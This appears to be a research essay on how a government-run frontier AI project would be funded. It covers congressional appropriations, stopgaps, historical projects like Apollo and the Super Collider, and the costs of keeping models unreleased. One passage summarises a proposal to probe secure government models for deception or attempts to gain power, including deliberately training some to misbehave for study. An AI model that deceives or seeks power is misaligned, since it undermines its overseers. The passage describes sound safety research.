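Heavy borrowing can also raise interest rates for everyone else. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the technology companies' borrowing could already do this. Four of the five companies spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. If the government borrowed instead of the companies, total demand for loans might not change much, and the government would probably pay a lower rate than they do. If it borrowed in addition to them, rates would be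 more likely to rise, which would make other investments, including private data centres, more expensive.

A project that replaced the commercial AI industry could also reduce the taxes that pay for it. The loss would be small at first because Nvidia would still make large profits by selling to the government, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which have operating losses, probably pay little corporate income tax. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the latest quarter. At the 21 percent federal corporate tax rate, a year at that pace would bring in up to $65 billion in taxes.

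The larger risk is to tax revenue from the rest of the economy. The federal government collects roughly 17 percent of GDP in revenue. If commercial AI would have made the economy 5 percent larger, a project that kept it from businesses would cost the Treasury about $280 billion a year, more than the whole Apollo-sized budget. The loss would grow with the value of the AI, so it would be largest when the project needed the most compute.

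## How budget money is granted, delayed and withdrawn

A project with an Apollo-sized budget would have to get its money from Congress every year. Congress usually votes late, and it can cancel money that agencies have not yet committed to contracts. A project without customers would have no other income in the meantime.

### From request to payment

A US agency starts preparing its budget request about 18 months before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, decides what goes into the president's request to Congress.

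Congress then decides separately whether to authorise a programme and whether to fund it. An authorisation sets up a programme or gives an agency the power to run it. It often names a sum, but the money itself comes from an appropriation. Congress regularly funds programmes whose authorisation has expired, and an agency can often start a project under existing legal powers, so the appropriation is usually the harder step. Appropriations come in 12 annual bills, which both chambers must pass in the same form before the president signs them.

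OMB then releases the money to the agency in instalments, and the agency signs contracts. Buying more of a service under an existing contract can take weeks, but a competition for a large new contract often takes a year or more.

The table compares the usual timing with the Energy Department's progress for fiscal 2027. The dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

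| Step | Usual timing | Energy Department, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | First Monday in February, often later | 3 April 2026 |
| Committee bills | Spring and summer | House committee in spring, Senate draft on 12 November |
| Start of the fiscal year | 1 October | Began under a stopgap law |
| Appropriation | Due by 1 October, usually months late | Not yet passed |
| Release by OMB | Within 30 days of the appropriation | |
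| Contract | Weeks to more than a year | |
| Payment | Within 30 days of a correct invoice | |

The delay is normal. The department's 2026 appropriation became law on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year it covered. If Congress passes the 2027 bills at the end of March, they will have taken almost a year from the president's request. By comparison, Anthropic raised $65 billion about two months after a strong quarter. The earlier calculation's extra year for appropriating money is therefore about right if a request succeeds the first time, but too short if the project also needs new contracts.

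Congress can move much faster in an emergency. It approved $40 billion three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Covid relief in 2020 took only weeks. But an AI system that had begun to speed up research inside a laboratory would be much less visible than those emergencies, and legislators might not agree on what it meant.

### What a stopgap law prevents

Congress has passed all its annual spending bills on time in only four years since 1976. In the other years, it has kept at least part of the government running with a continuing resolution. The current one passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to APPA, an association of public power utilities. None of the 12 annual bills had become law by then.

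The law continues 2026 projects at 2026 spending rates. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the law's provisions, lists the usual restrictions. Agencies may not use the money for activities that had no funding and authority in 2026, and they must spend as little as they can. The Defense Department may not start new programmes, enter multiyear contracts or increase production rates.

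These restrictions exist because the final bill may reject a new programme. If an agency could hire staff and sign contracts in October, it would decide whether to fund the programme before Congress did.

For an AI project, the limit on growth could matter more than the ban on new programmes. A project the Defense Department already ran could keep buying chips, but not at a faster rate. In the growth model, its budget response would be zero while the stopgap lasted, however capable its AI became.

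Usually this only delays the money, because the final bill provides the full amount for the year, but sometimes there is no final bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* lists four years since 2000 in which Congress put at least some agencies on a stopgap for the whole year. In 2025 it did so for all 12 bills. If a project's budget needs to grow by 85 percent a year, the rate that goes with a budget response of 0.8, one frozen year would leave the budget 46 percent below its planned path in every later year, unless Congress made up the missed increase.

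Congress can make exceptions, called anomalies. The current stopgap, for example, lets the Navy spend fast enough to finish ships under construction. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the White House has asked for more exceptions in the next stopgap, including money for defence, wildfires and the Golden Dome missile defence system. An AI project that most legislators considered urgent would probably get an exception too.

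The stopgap also extends the Defense Production Act, but only until 11 December 2026. That law lets the government place priority orders, so it can get chips without outbidding other buyers. An AI project that relied on these orders would need Congress to keep renewing the law as well as the budget.

If a stopgap expires and Congress has not passed another, agencies without money must suspend everything except essential work. This happened twice in the first half of 2026. The second shutdown affected only the Department of Homeland Security and lasted from 14 February to 30 April. A government data centre could keep running during a shutdown if officials classed it as essential or had money left from earlier years, but new orders would be more likely to stop.

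### Promises that an agency cannot make

The Antideficiency Act forbids officials from spending more than Congress has appropriated or committing money before Congress appropriates it. Private developers face no such rule. An agency with a one-year appropriation could not sign contracts like Anthropic's, which run to 2045.

An agency could sign a one-year contract with options to extend, but the supplier would bear the risk that Congress would not fund the later years. A cloud company asked to build a data centre on those terms would probably want a higher price or a large cancellation payment. Congress can also authorise multiyear contracts, which the Defense Department uses for ships and aircraft. These normally cover up to five years, and the largest need specific approval. The broad multiyear contracting authority that the US-China Commission requested would address this risk.

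Congress can also provide money for more than one year at a time. A multi-year appropriation gives an agency longer to commit the money. In 2025, for instance, Congress gave the agency responsible for nuclear warheads $3.9 billion that it can use until 2029. With an advance appropriation, Congress votes money now for a later year. The 2021 infrastructure law, for example, gave the Energy Department money for each year from 2022 to 2026. Either arrangement would protect an AI project against late budgets and shutdowns and let its suppliers plan.

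Neither arrangement binds a later Congress. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the Energy Department money for clean energy, some of it available into 2027. After the 2024 election, a new Congress cancelled everything the department had not yet committed. The Congressional Research Service reports that, for 2027, the administration has asked Congress to cancel another $15.2 billion of the department's money from the infrastructure law. Contracts are harder to undo, so officials who feared that the next election would end a project's funding would have good reason to sign its contracts quickly.

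The president can also hold money back. The law lets him withhold funds for 45 days while Congress considers his request to cancel them. In August 2025 President Trump sent such a request for $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. The Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion of it frozen. An AI project would therefore still need White House support after Congress had voted to fund it.

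Congress still has to vote on classified appropriations, but it puts the details in an annex that only some members and staff normally study. That would shield a project from public debate and from many legislators who might oppose it. Hiding a large project this way would be hard. The whole US intelligence budget was about $106 billion in 2024, less than half of an Apollo-sized budget today, and chip makers' accounts and electricity demand would reveal a buyer of that size.

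### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the closest thing the United States has to an official "Manhattan Project" for AI, connects the Energy Department's supercomputers, laboratories and data so that scientists can use AI in their research. It is not a frontier-model project. The executive order that created it covers scientific models trained on federal data and AI agents that test hypotheses (Federal Register, 2025). President Trump compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. An executive order cannot provide new money, and this one made the platform's first demonstration "subject to available appropriations" (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025).

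For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's new Office of AI and Quantum, which oversees Genesis. The money would support quantum computing and three AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). It would come from funds that Congress approved for hydrogen projects in 2021, so the request would not increase total spending.

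The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill. It expressed support for Genesis but asked for more detail on the programme's costs and infrastructure, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). The committee's own summary lists Genesis among the work it supports within an $8.5 billion budget for the Office of Science.

In November, the Senate committee's draft offered up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. That is 39 percent of the $1.2 billion request, though the two figures cover somewhat different activities. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, says both chambers rejected the request, but only their committees have decided so far.

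Both amounts are small compared with what a frontier AI company spends on compute. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $467.8 million on compute and infrastructure in just over four days and $1.2 billion in eleven days.

At the end of November the department was still funded at 2026 levels under a stopgap due to expire on 11 December. Trapnell reports that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. The March date would keep Genesis on the previous year's budget for half of fiscal 2027 and leave the final decision to the Congress elected in November, which takes office in January.

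Genesis depends heavily on contributions. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. These companies are supplying a government program, the reverse of a government paying for a private developer's chips. The agencies' money may come at the expense of other science, since total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs Genesis, disputes reports that the department is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

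In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil describes Genesis as a ten-year effort and asks Congress for larger appropriations and a bipartisan law that would give the programme a permanent legal basis. Without that law, a later president could end Genesis with another executive order.

Genesis shows how the ordinary budget process works for a popular AI programme that few people regard as an emergency. It is weaker evidence of how Congress would fund a frontier project, because Congress might see such a project as a matter of survival.

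### What decides renewal

Three large American projects show how differently Congress can treat expensive research. The table gives approximate spending in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The NASA figures cover the whole agency, of which Apollo was the largest part. The last column shows federal appropriations for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas.

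| Year of funding | Manhattan Project, from 1942 | NASA, from 1961 | Super Collider, from 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 744 | 100 |
| 2 | 344 | 1,257 | 220 |
| 3 | 939 | 2,552 | 240 |
| 4 | 610 | 4,171 | 480 |
| 5 | 281 | 5,092 | 520 |
| 6 | | 5,933 | 640, to close it down |
| 7 | | 5,425 | |
| 8 | | 4,722 | |
| 9 | | 4,251 | |
| 10 | | 3,752 | |

The Manhattan Project's leaders hardly had to ask for renewed funding. The first money came from funds that President Roosevelt controlled, and the Army then hid the project in broad wartime appropriations. In February 1944, with spending near its peak, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told three House leaders about the bomb. A few leading senators heard about it in June. The lawmakers agreed to get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for.

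The Manhattan Project still carried political risk despite its secrecy. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the office that coordinated war production, warned Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion with no certainty of a result, and that it would face a relentless investigation if it failed. Members of the House appropriations committee visited the project's uranium plants in Tennessee that May.

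The government could hide the project because, even at its peak, it took only about 1.2 percent of US military spending. A project that took the same share of GDP today as that one did then would use about 12 percent of the defence budget, which legislators would notice.

Apollo was public from the start. President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. NASA's spending grew by about 78 percent a year over the next three years, close to the 85 percent in the stopgap example. So Congress can raise a budget that fast, at least when the budget starts small and the country has a visible rival.

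Congress gave NASA $5.1 billion of the $5.7 billion that Kennedy requested for 1964, and NASA's spending grew by only 19 percent a year over the next two years. Spending peaked in 1966 and had fallen by 28 percent by the fiscal year that ended in June 1969, three weeks before the first Moon landing. NASA had finished most of its construction by then, but the Vietnam War and social programmes were also competing for money, and the United States was clearly winning the race to the Moon. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last planned Moon missions.

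The Super Collider had no comparable rival. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate was about $11 billion, and the Cold War was over. Foreign governments had not provided the money its supporters hoped for. The other states that had competed to host it had less reason to support it once the department picked Texas.

The House voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider in 1992, but the Senate saved it. That year's election brought more than a hundred new members into the House, which voted against the project again in June 1993, by 280 to 150, and refused to give way when the Senate tried to restore the money. Congress cancelled the project that October. It had cost about $2 billion, including some $400 million from Texas. Its federal budget had never fallen until the year it ended.

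The day before that June vote, the House had voted 216 to 215 against cancelling the International Space Station's predecessor. That station was also over budget, but it had international partners and contractors in many more states.

A visible threat and a broad coalition seem to explain these decisions better than technical progress does. NASA's budget fell while Apollo was succeeding, and the Super Collider lost its funding for reasons other than a failure of the physics. This suggests that even a large AI budget could respond weakly to gains in capability. But we cannot estimate the strength of that response from three projects, and none of them could have automated its own research or strengthened the whole economy.

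Funding that rose and then fell, as Apollo's did, would also suit an AI project less well than it suited a Moon landing. NASA could cut spending after it had built its launch pads and designed its rockets. An AI project may need more compute for each new model, and its old chips lose value quickly, so its funding would fall when it needed the most money.

### Projects that expect a rescue

Government projects can also last too long. In the 1970s, the Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms rarely closed when they lost money, because the government covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy loans. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must eventually cover its costs from its own income or shut down.

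Merely expecting a rescue gives managers less reason to cut costs or abandon a bad plan and more reason to ask for extra materials, since somebody else will pay. Kornai argued that this was one cause of the chronic shortages in socialist economies.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that even a sensible funder can end up finishing a project it would not have started had it known the full cost. Suppose a government spends $100 billion on a new way of training AI and then learns that it works badly. Another $100 billion would fix it and produce a model worth $150 billion. The whole project would lose $50 billion, but the first $100 billion can't be recovered. Spending the second $100 billion brings a gain of $50 billion, so the government pays.

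More generally, a rescue makes sense after the fact, but not beforehand, whenever

c₂ < R < c₁ + c₂

where c₁ is the first payment, c₂ is the cost of the rescue and R is the value of the result. Researchers who foresee the second payment have less reason to report problems early. A government could avoid this by refusing all rescues in advance, but few people would believe it if the project were the country's only frontier developer.

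A soft budget constraint could both speed up and slow down a takeoff. The project might get more compute than a private developer could afford, but use it less well. It would be under less pressure to find algorithms that need fewer chips, which would weaken the software loop. Investors can compare Anthropic with OpenAI, but legislators funding a project with no domestic rival would have trouble telling whether slow progress came from poor management or from a hard problem.

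In the nineteenth century, some agencies spent their annual budgets within months, leaving Congress to choose between giving them more money and letting their work stop. The Antideficiency Act is partly a defence against this tactic. It limits the tactic, but Congress can still vote more money for an agency that runs short.

Private developers don't always face a hard budget constraint either. OpenAI can lose money for years as long as investors expect later profits, and cloud companies that have invested in a developer have reasons to keep it in business. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for data centres, and withdrew the suggestion the same day. A privately owned company could expect a rescue if the government considered it too important to fail.

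A soft constraint can also turn hard without much warning, as the Super Collider's did in 1993.

### Daily prices and annual votes

Investors change their minds every day, but a developer they turn away can usually try again within months. A rival with better sales may still raise money, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026.

Markets can also overreact in both directions. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, after investors had paid far too much for internet companies. Sound businesses lost access to capital along with weak ones. A similar fall during a takeoff could slow the growth of compute for years, for reasons unrelated to the technology.

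A government budget would protect a project from investor panic. In 2009, as private investment collapsed, Congress increased research funding as part of its economic stimulus. But a government-funded project would depend on one annual appropriation decision. If it had a one in ten chance of cancellation each year, it would have a 59 percent chance of surviving five annual votes. That risk would discourage suppliers from building factories to serve the project, even in years when its budget was growing.

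Britain is a small example of how politics can affect the timing of AI compute funding. In August 2024, a month after taking office, a new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by its Conservative predecessor, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Labour said the Conservatives had never set the money aside. In June 2025 the same government promised up to £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer. AI had improved a good deal in the meantime, but the change of government and its spending review determined the dates.

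Threats can increase funding just as suddenly. If a rival country announced a major AI advance, Congress might double a project's budget in one vote, while investors might worry that the advance would hurt American companies' sales. Budget funding would therefore make compute growth depend more on political events and less on whether customers found AI useful.

### How published proposals would pay

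Most proposals for a national AI project describe its purpose in more detail than its annual budget. Neither Aschenbrenner nor the US-China Commission set out a series of appropriations.

Berg and Ho assumed that spending would stay at its peak for three years. Apollo fits this assumption fairly well, since NASA's spending over its three highest consecutive years averaged 92 percent of its peak. The Manhattan Project fits less well, with a three-year average of only 67 percent.

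In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Private AI spending has achieved this kind of exponential growth. Congress did not adopt the schedule, and federal spending stayed far below it.

A smaller plan had a similar outcome. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource to give university researchers access to computing power. The National Science Foundation started a pilot in 2024 that relied on existing agency budgets and company donations, much as Genesis has since.

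European proposals often take CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a "CERN for AI" would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. Under a treaty, CERN's member states contribute in proportion to their national income. A country that wants to leave must give notice and keep paying until the end of the following year, so one country's election cannot end the project.

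That arrangement helped CERN build the Large Hadron Collider, which its members approved a year after Congress cancelled the American accelerator. When costs overran in 2001, CERN cut other work and borrowed from the European Investment Bank. It could borrow because lenders expected its members to keep paying. But CERN's annual budget is well under $2 billion, and the treaty gives every member a say in any increase. A frontier AI project would need its members to agree on far larger sums and raise them quickly.

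## What changes when a project does not need to release its models

A project funded by government appropriations doesn't need customers, so it can keep its models internal. Its researchers would get the chips that customers would have used. But nobody outside the project could use the AI, so the project would lose the other benefits of outside use as well as sales.

### Moving compute from customers to research

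Anthropic used about 40 percent of its compute to serve customers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates, mainly from press reports, that the company spent $2.7 billion on serving compute and $4.1 billion on compute for research and development. OpenAI's share has varied widely. Epoch AI puts its spending on serving compute at about $1.8 billion in 2024, and Sacra, an investor research firm, puts it at $8.4 billion in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's total cloud bill as $16.3 billion for 2025, and Brockman's testimony gives $50 billion for 2026. These figures imply that serving customers took about half of the total in 2025 and will take just over a quarter in 2026.

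The table adds two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The last two columns show the effect of moving all serving compute to research. "Months of growth" is how long compute would take to grow by the same factor at 3.3 times a year, the average growth rate for the world's AI chips since 2022.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Share for customers | Gain in research compute | Months of growth |
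|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | 1.36 times | 3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.9 billion | $8.4 billion | 52% | 2.06 times | 7 |
| OpenAI, 2026 (projected) | $35.9 billion | $14.1 billion | 28% | 1.39 times | 3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | 1.66 times | 5 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 1.27 times | 2 |
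| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 1.05 times | less than 1 |

The OpenAI figures for 2025 and 2026 are rough because they combine different sources. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, which would lower the share for customers to 46 percent even if all of it went on compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030. Training accounts for nearly $440 billion of that, which leaves about a third for running the models. Anthropic has not published its current split.

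If a developer uses 40 of its 100 units of compute to run its service and 60 for research, closing the service multiplies its research compute by 1.67. At 3.3 times a year, compute grows that much in about five months. At the latest rate of 2.6 times a year, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it takes a little over six.

Some of the serving compute might not be available for research, because a developer may have no power to reassign chips that run its models on other companies' platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude this way, and Epoch AI estimates that this used roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. If those chips were not reassigned, research compute would rise by a factor of 1.5, worth about four months.

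Most of the extra compute would probably go to experiments. Epoch AI found that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs that produced released models. The rest went to smaller trial runs, artificial training data and basic research.

The compute used to serve customers also earns money. In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on it and took in $4.5 billion of revenue, which was more than the company spent on research compute. A government that shut down the service would have to replace most of that revenue just to keep the same chips. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's sales come to $68 billion a year, more than half of what the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would equal today.

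### Why the gain comes only once

A project's research compute is its total compute multiplied by the share that goes to research. The project can increase research compute by raising that share, but only until the share reaches 100 percent. After that, research compute grows only as fast as total compute.

In Gan's takeoff scenario, a developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research and 45 percent to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. If the customers' chips moved to capability research at the start, the takeoff would last a little under 15 months. If total compute also stopped growing, it would last 23 months, so a closed project with a fixed stock of chips would be slower than the open developer. To match the developer's 18 months, the closed project's compute would have to grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year,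 compared with four for the developer.

The closed project's advantage in research compute can also disappear quickly. Suppose its budget is flat, so its compute grows by 50 percent a year. A commercial developer starts with the same amount of compute, increases it 3.3-fold each year, and keeps using 40 percent of it to serve customers. After eight months, the developer has more compute for research.

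Commercial developers can also shift some of their compute from serving customers to research. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, the leading company uses only 13 percent of its compute to serve customers at the end of 2027. If a government closed the service at that point, research compute would rise by only 15 percent.

### What users teach a developer

A developer with customers can learn from their conversations, the faults they report and what they choose to pay for. Researchers have theories about how much the conversations improve models, but hardly any measurements.

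In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report on competition between countries, Sytsma (2026) needed a number for how much developers learn from the use of their AI. Sytsma described it as "entirely without empirical precedent" and tried values across the full range from zero to one. At zero, developers learn nothing from use, while at one, a country with 10 percent more AI in use than its rival would gain about 10 percent in AI quality every year.

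Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, present a theory of the "data flywheel", in which better models attract more users, whose feedback improves the models further. If developers learn from data fast enough relative to how quickly it goes out of date, one company ends up with the whole market. A closed project would not benefit from this loop, but a commercial rival abroad still could.

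In Zhang and Zhang's model, compute is a poor substitute for data. If the two have equal weight and returns to scale are constant (simplifications of their version), the rate at which a developer builds new capability is proportional to

(½C^(−0.2) + ½D^(−0.2))^(−5)

where C is compute and D is data. Ten times as much of both gives ten times the result. Ten times as much compute with the same data gives only 2.8 times. D covers all useful data, though, and a closed project would lose only the part that comes from customers.

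That part matters less if something else can replace it. Cunningham and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including the data that developers buy or create after a model's first stage of training. They think AI could help produce more of this data, for instance by designing practice tasks whose answers a computer can check. A closed project could do this just as well as a company. It could also let government staff use its models, although a few million officials do a narrower range of work than the hundreds of millions of people who use commercial ones.

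Rare faults are harder to find without releasing the model. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations a day would see it about once in 100 days, while a service that handles a billion a day would produce it 1,000 times a day. Automated tests can also run in large numbers, but they cover only situations that somebody thought to test. However, a fault that customers discover may already have hurt them.

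Customers also show whether a better test score means a more useful model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that people disliked both. He links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to how its models compared with rivals' in practice. Seasonal demand may also have played a part. A closed project's researchers would notice if a model was bad at AI research, because they would use it for that work every day. They would learn much less about whether it could manage a hospital's records or run a factory.

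### AI that the rest of the economy cannot use

Sytsma mainly studies what happens when a country does deploy its AI. In the report, a decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the rival can no longer catch up. Better AI leads to wider use, which improves the AI further and brings in income to pay for more hardware.

The core of the model is two equations. Let x be the leading country's advantage in AI quality and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale. After any head start has ended, and while hardware is plentiful,

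dx/dt = −c₁x + bz

dz/dt = rx − c₂z

The lead grows by itself when br > c₁c₂, where b is how much use improves AI, r is how much improvements in AI widen its use, and c₁ and c₂ are the rates at which the rival catches up. (These letters differ from the report's.)

In one of Sytsma's examples, b and r are both 0.9, and c₁ and c₂ are both 0.2. Then br is 0.81 and c₁c₂ is 0.04, so both advantages grow, doubling roughly every year until hardware runs short. Sytsma doesn't model a closed project, but setting z to zero represents one. With the same numbers, the lead in quality then halves every three and a half years. If the rival uses its own AI widely, z is negative and the lead shrinks faster.

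However, the software loop can also operate in a contest between two countries. If better AI speeds up AI research strongly enough, c₁ becomes negative and the lead in quality grows even when nobody outside the project uses the AI.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. In about half of them, the leader's income rose to at least 100 times the follower's. Of those cases, 96 percent involved AI that strengthened its own research. Nearly all the others came from reinvestment, in which income from AI pays for hardware that allows more use.

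The 96 percent depends heavily on the values Sytsma chose to try. The range for c₁ runs from 0.3 down to −0.5, so AI strengthens its own research by assumption in about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations. Of those, 1,942 reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 (about 5 percent) of the other 1,500 or so. The simulations suggest that use and reinvestment alone rarely produce a gap that large within 20 years, but they don't measure how likely self-improving AI is.

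How widely AI is used still matters. Sytsma measures success by national income, and AI that stays inside a project raises nobody's income. A closed project with self-improving AI could build a huge technical lead but have almost no economic lead until it let others use the technology.

Chip production is the part of the economy that matters most to the project. Better AI could help engineers design chips, run factories with fewer defects and build power stations sooner. A project could share its AI with only a few chip designers. Manufacturing would be harder to speed up this way, because it depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and elsewhere, and on thousands of smaller suppliers. Giving all of them access would come close to a public release.

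Over a longer takeoff, the project would also miss the economic growth that could pay for its chips. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they can keep growing fourfold a year only if total capital spending on AI more than doubles annually. If spending starts at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, doubling every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

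The longer the takeoff, the more a closed project would lose by keeping its AI from manufacturers. In an 18-month takeoff, it would lose little, because new chip factories would open too late to help. In a takeoff of five or ten years, the loss could easily outweigh the five months it gained by taking the customers' chips.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

People outside AI companies follow progress mainly by using the models, testing them and looking at sales. If a project released nothing, outsiders would lose all three sources of information. Capability could then rise quickly while the visible economy barely changed.

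Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a gap could open even without secrecy. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI might become far better than people at well-defined technical problems but remain mediocre at messier work. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster with little effect on economic output. The researchers consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in broad capabilities.

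A closed project's AI could be good at everything while productivity statistics stayed flat. Outsiders would not know from those statistics whether the AI couldn't do most jobs or wasn't allowed to.

Economic statistics are a weak guide to AI progress even when companies release their models. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, although AI had progressed very fast in that time. If a project kept its models closed, the statistics would mostly reflect its purchases. A flat annual budget of $300 billion would add at most about 1 percent to US GDP in its first year and nothing to growth after that, however capable the AI became.

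Outsiders could still estimate the project's compute, though less well than they estimate a company's today. OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power its data centres had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used that figure to calculate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave 1.64 million.

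Estimates for a more private company are less consistent. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's data centre power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's. A closed project might publish neither figure, so analysts would have to rely on satellite pictures, electricity demand and chip makers' accounts.

If researchers tripled algorithmic efficiency in a year, the data centres would look the same and draw the same power. In a takeoff driven mainly by the software loop, outsiders could therefore track the chips accurately and still miss most of the progress.

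The takeoff could be nearly over by Bostrom's measure before it had begun by Christiano's, which depends on economic growth. In a takeoff of 18 months, government statisticians would publish about six quarterly growth figures, which might all look normal. Legislators voting on the project's budget would have little information except the project's own reports.

If the project later released its AI, several years of economic change could happen at once. Cunningham and colleagues think that faster technological change is probably harder to adjust to, for example in the labour market. A commercial developer that released each model as it was developed would spread the adjustment over a longer period and give people earlier warning.

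### Paying for models with no commercial value

The strongest argument for building models that nobody would buy is that a government could learn what AI will be able to do before companies can afford to build it. The Foundation for American Innovation made this case in May 2023. Its proposed safety project would train models far larger than private companies found economical, in secure government data centres cut off from outside networks. Researchers could look for deception or attempts to gain power, and deliberately train some models to behave badly in order to study them. Companies would carry on with low-risk commercial work.

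The foundation thought this would be cheap. It suggested that several billion dollars would be enough to push training to its limits. For comparison, it estimated that training GPT-4 cost no more than $200 million and that the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's dollars.

Private spending now exceeds those amounts. OpenAI's planned compute bill for 2026 is twice the foundation's figure for the Manhattan Project, and several billion dollars would pay for about a month of that compute. If OpenAI spends a tenth of its research compute on final training runs, as it did in 2024, those runs will cost about $3.6 billion this year.

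More compute and better algorithms have together had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12 to 15 each year. By a rough calculation, a government that wanted to see next year's capabilities now, with this year's algorithms, would therefore need runs costing about $43–54 billion. Seeing two years ahead would cost $500–800 billion, more than data centre customers pay Nvidia in a year. A budget the size of the Apollo programme's could pay for only the one-year preview.

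Even a year's warning could be valuable, but it would be incomplete because a laboratory can measure what a model can do more easily than what people would do with it. The foundation itself saw benefits in releasing models while they are still weak, since developers learn about safety from the results. It also accepted that a very large training run might unexpectedly produce a dangerous superintelligence, and preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions.

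The argument is stronger for research that companies neglect for reasons other than its size. In 2023 the foundation pointed out that no company was racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that were easier to understand but performed worse. Customers still have little reason to pay for such a model. Governments could fund this work for a small fraction of what a frontier project costs, without closing anyone's service.

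### Private companies with unreleased models

Companies already withhold some of their best models for a time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of putting it on general sale, because it was so good at finding software security flaws. Anthropic's own staff could use it in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison in which the model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for 2025's Claude models.

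Investors did not object. Anthropic raised its $65 billion in late May, less than two months after it announced the model. But its revenue also more than doubled that quarter because of the models it did sell, so we can't infer from this whether investors would fund a company with no sales.

In July 2025, OpenAI also announced a result from an unreleased model, which outsiders knew about only because the company chose to tell them. OpenAI said that the model had reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

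A better test of investors' patience is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. The company said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. It raised $1 billion that year and about $2 billion more in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The total would cover about four weeks of Anthropic's current spending on compute, so investors will fund a closed project at least on a small scale.

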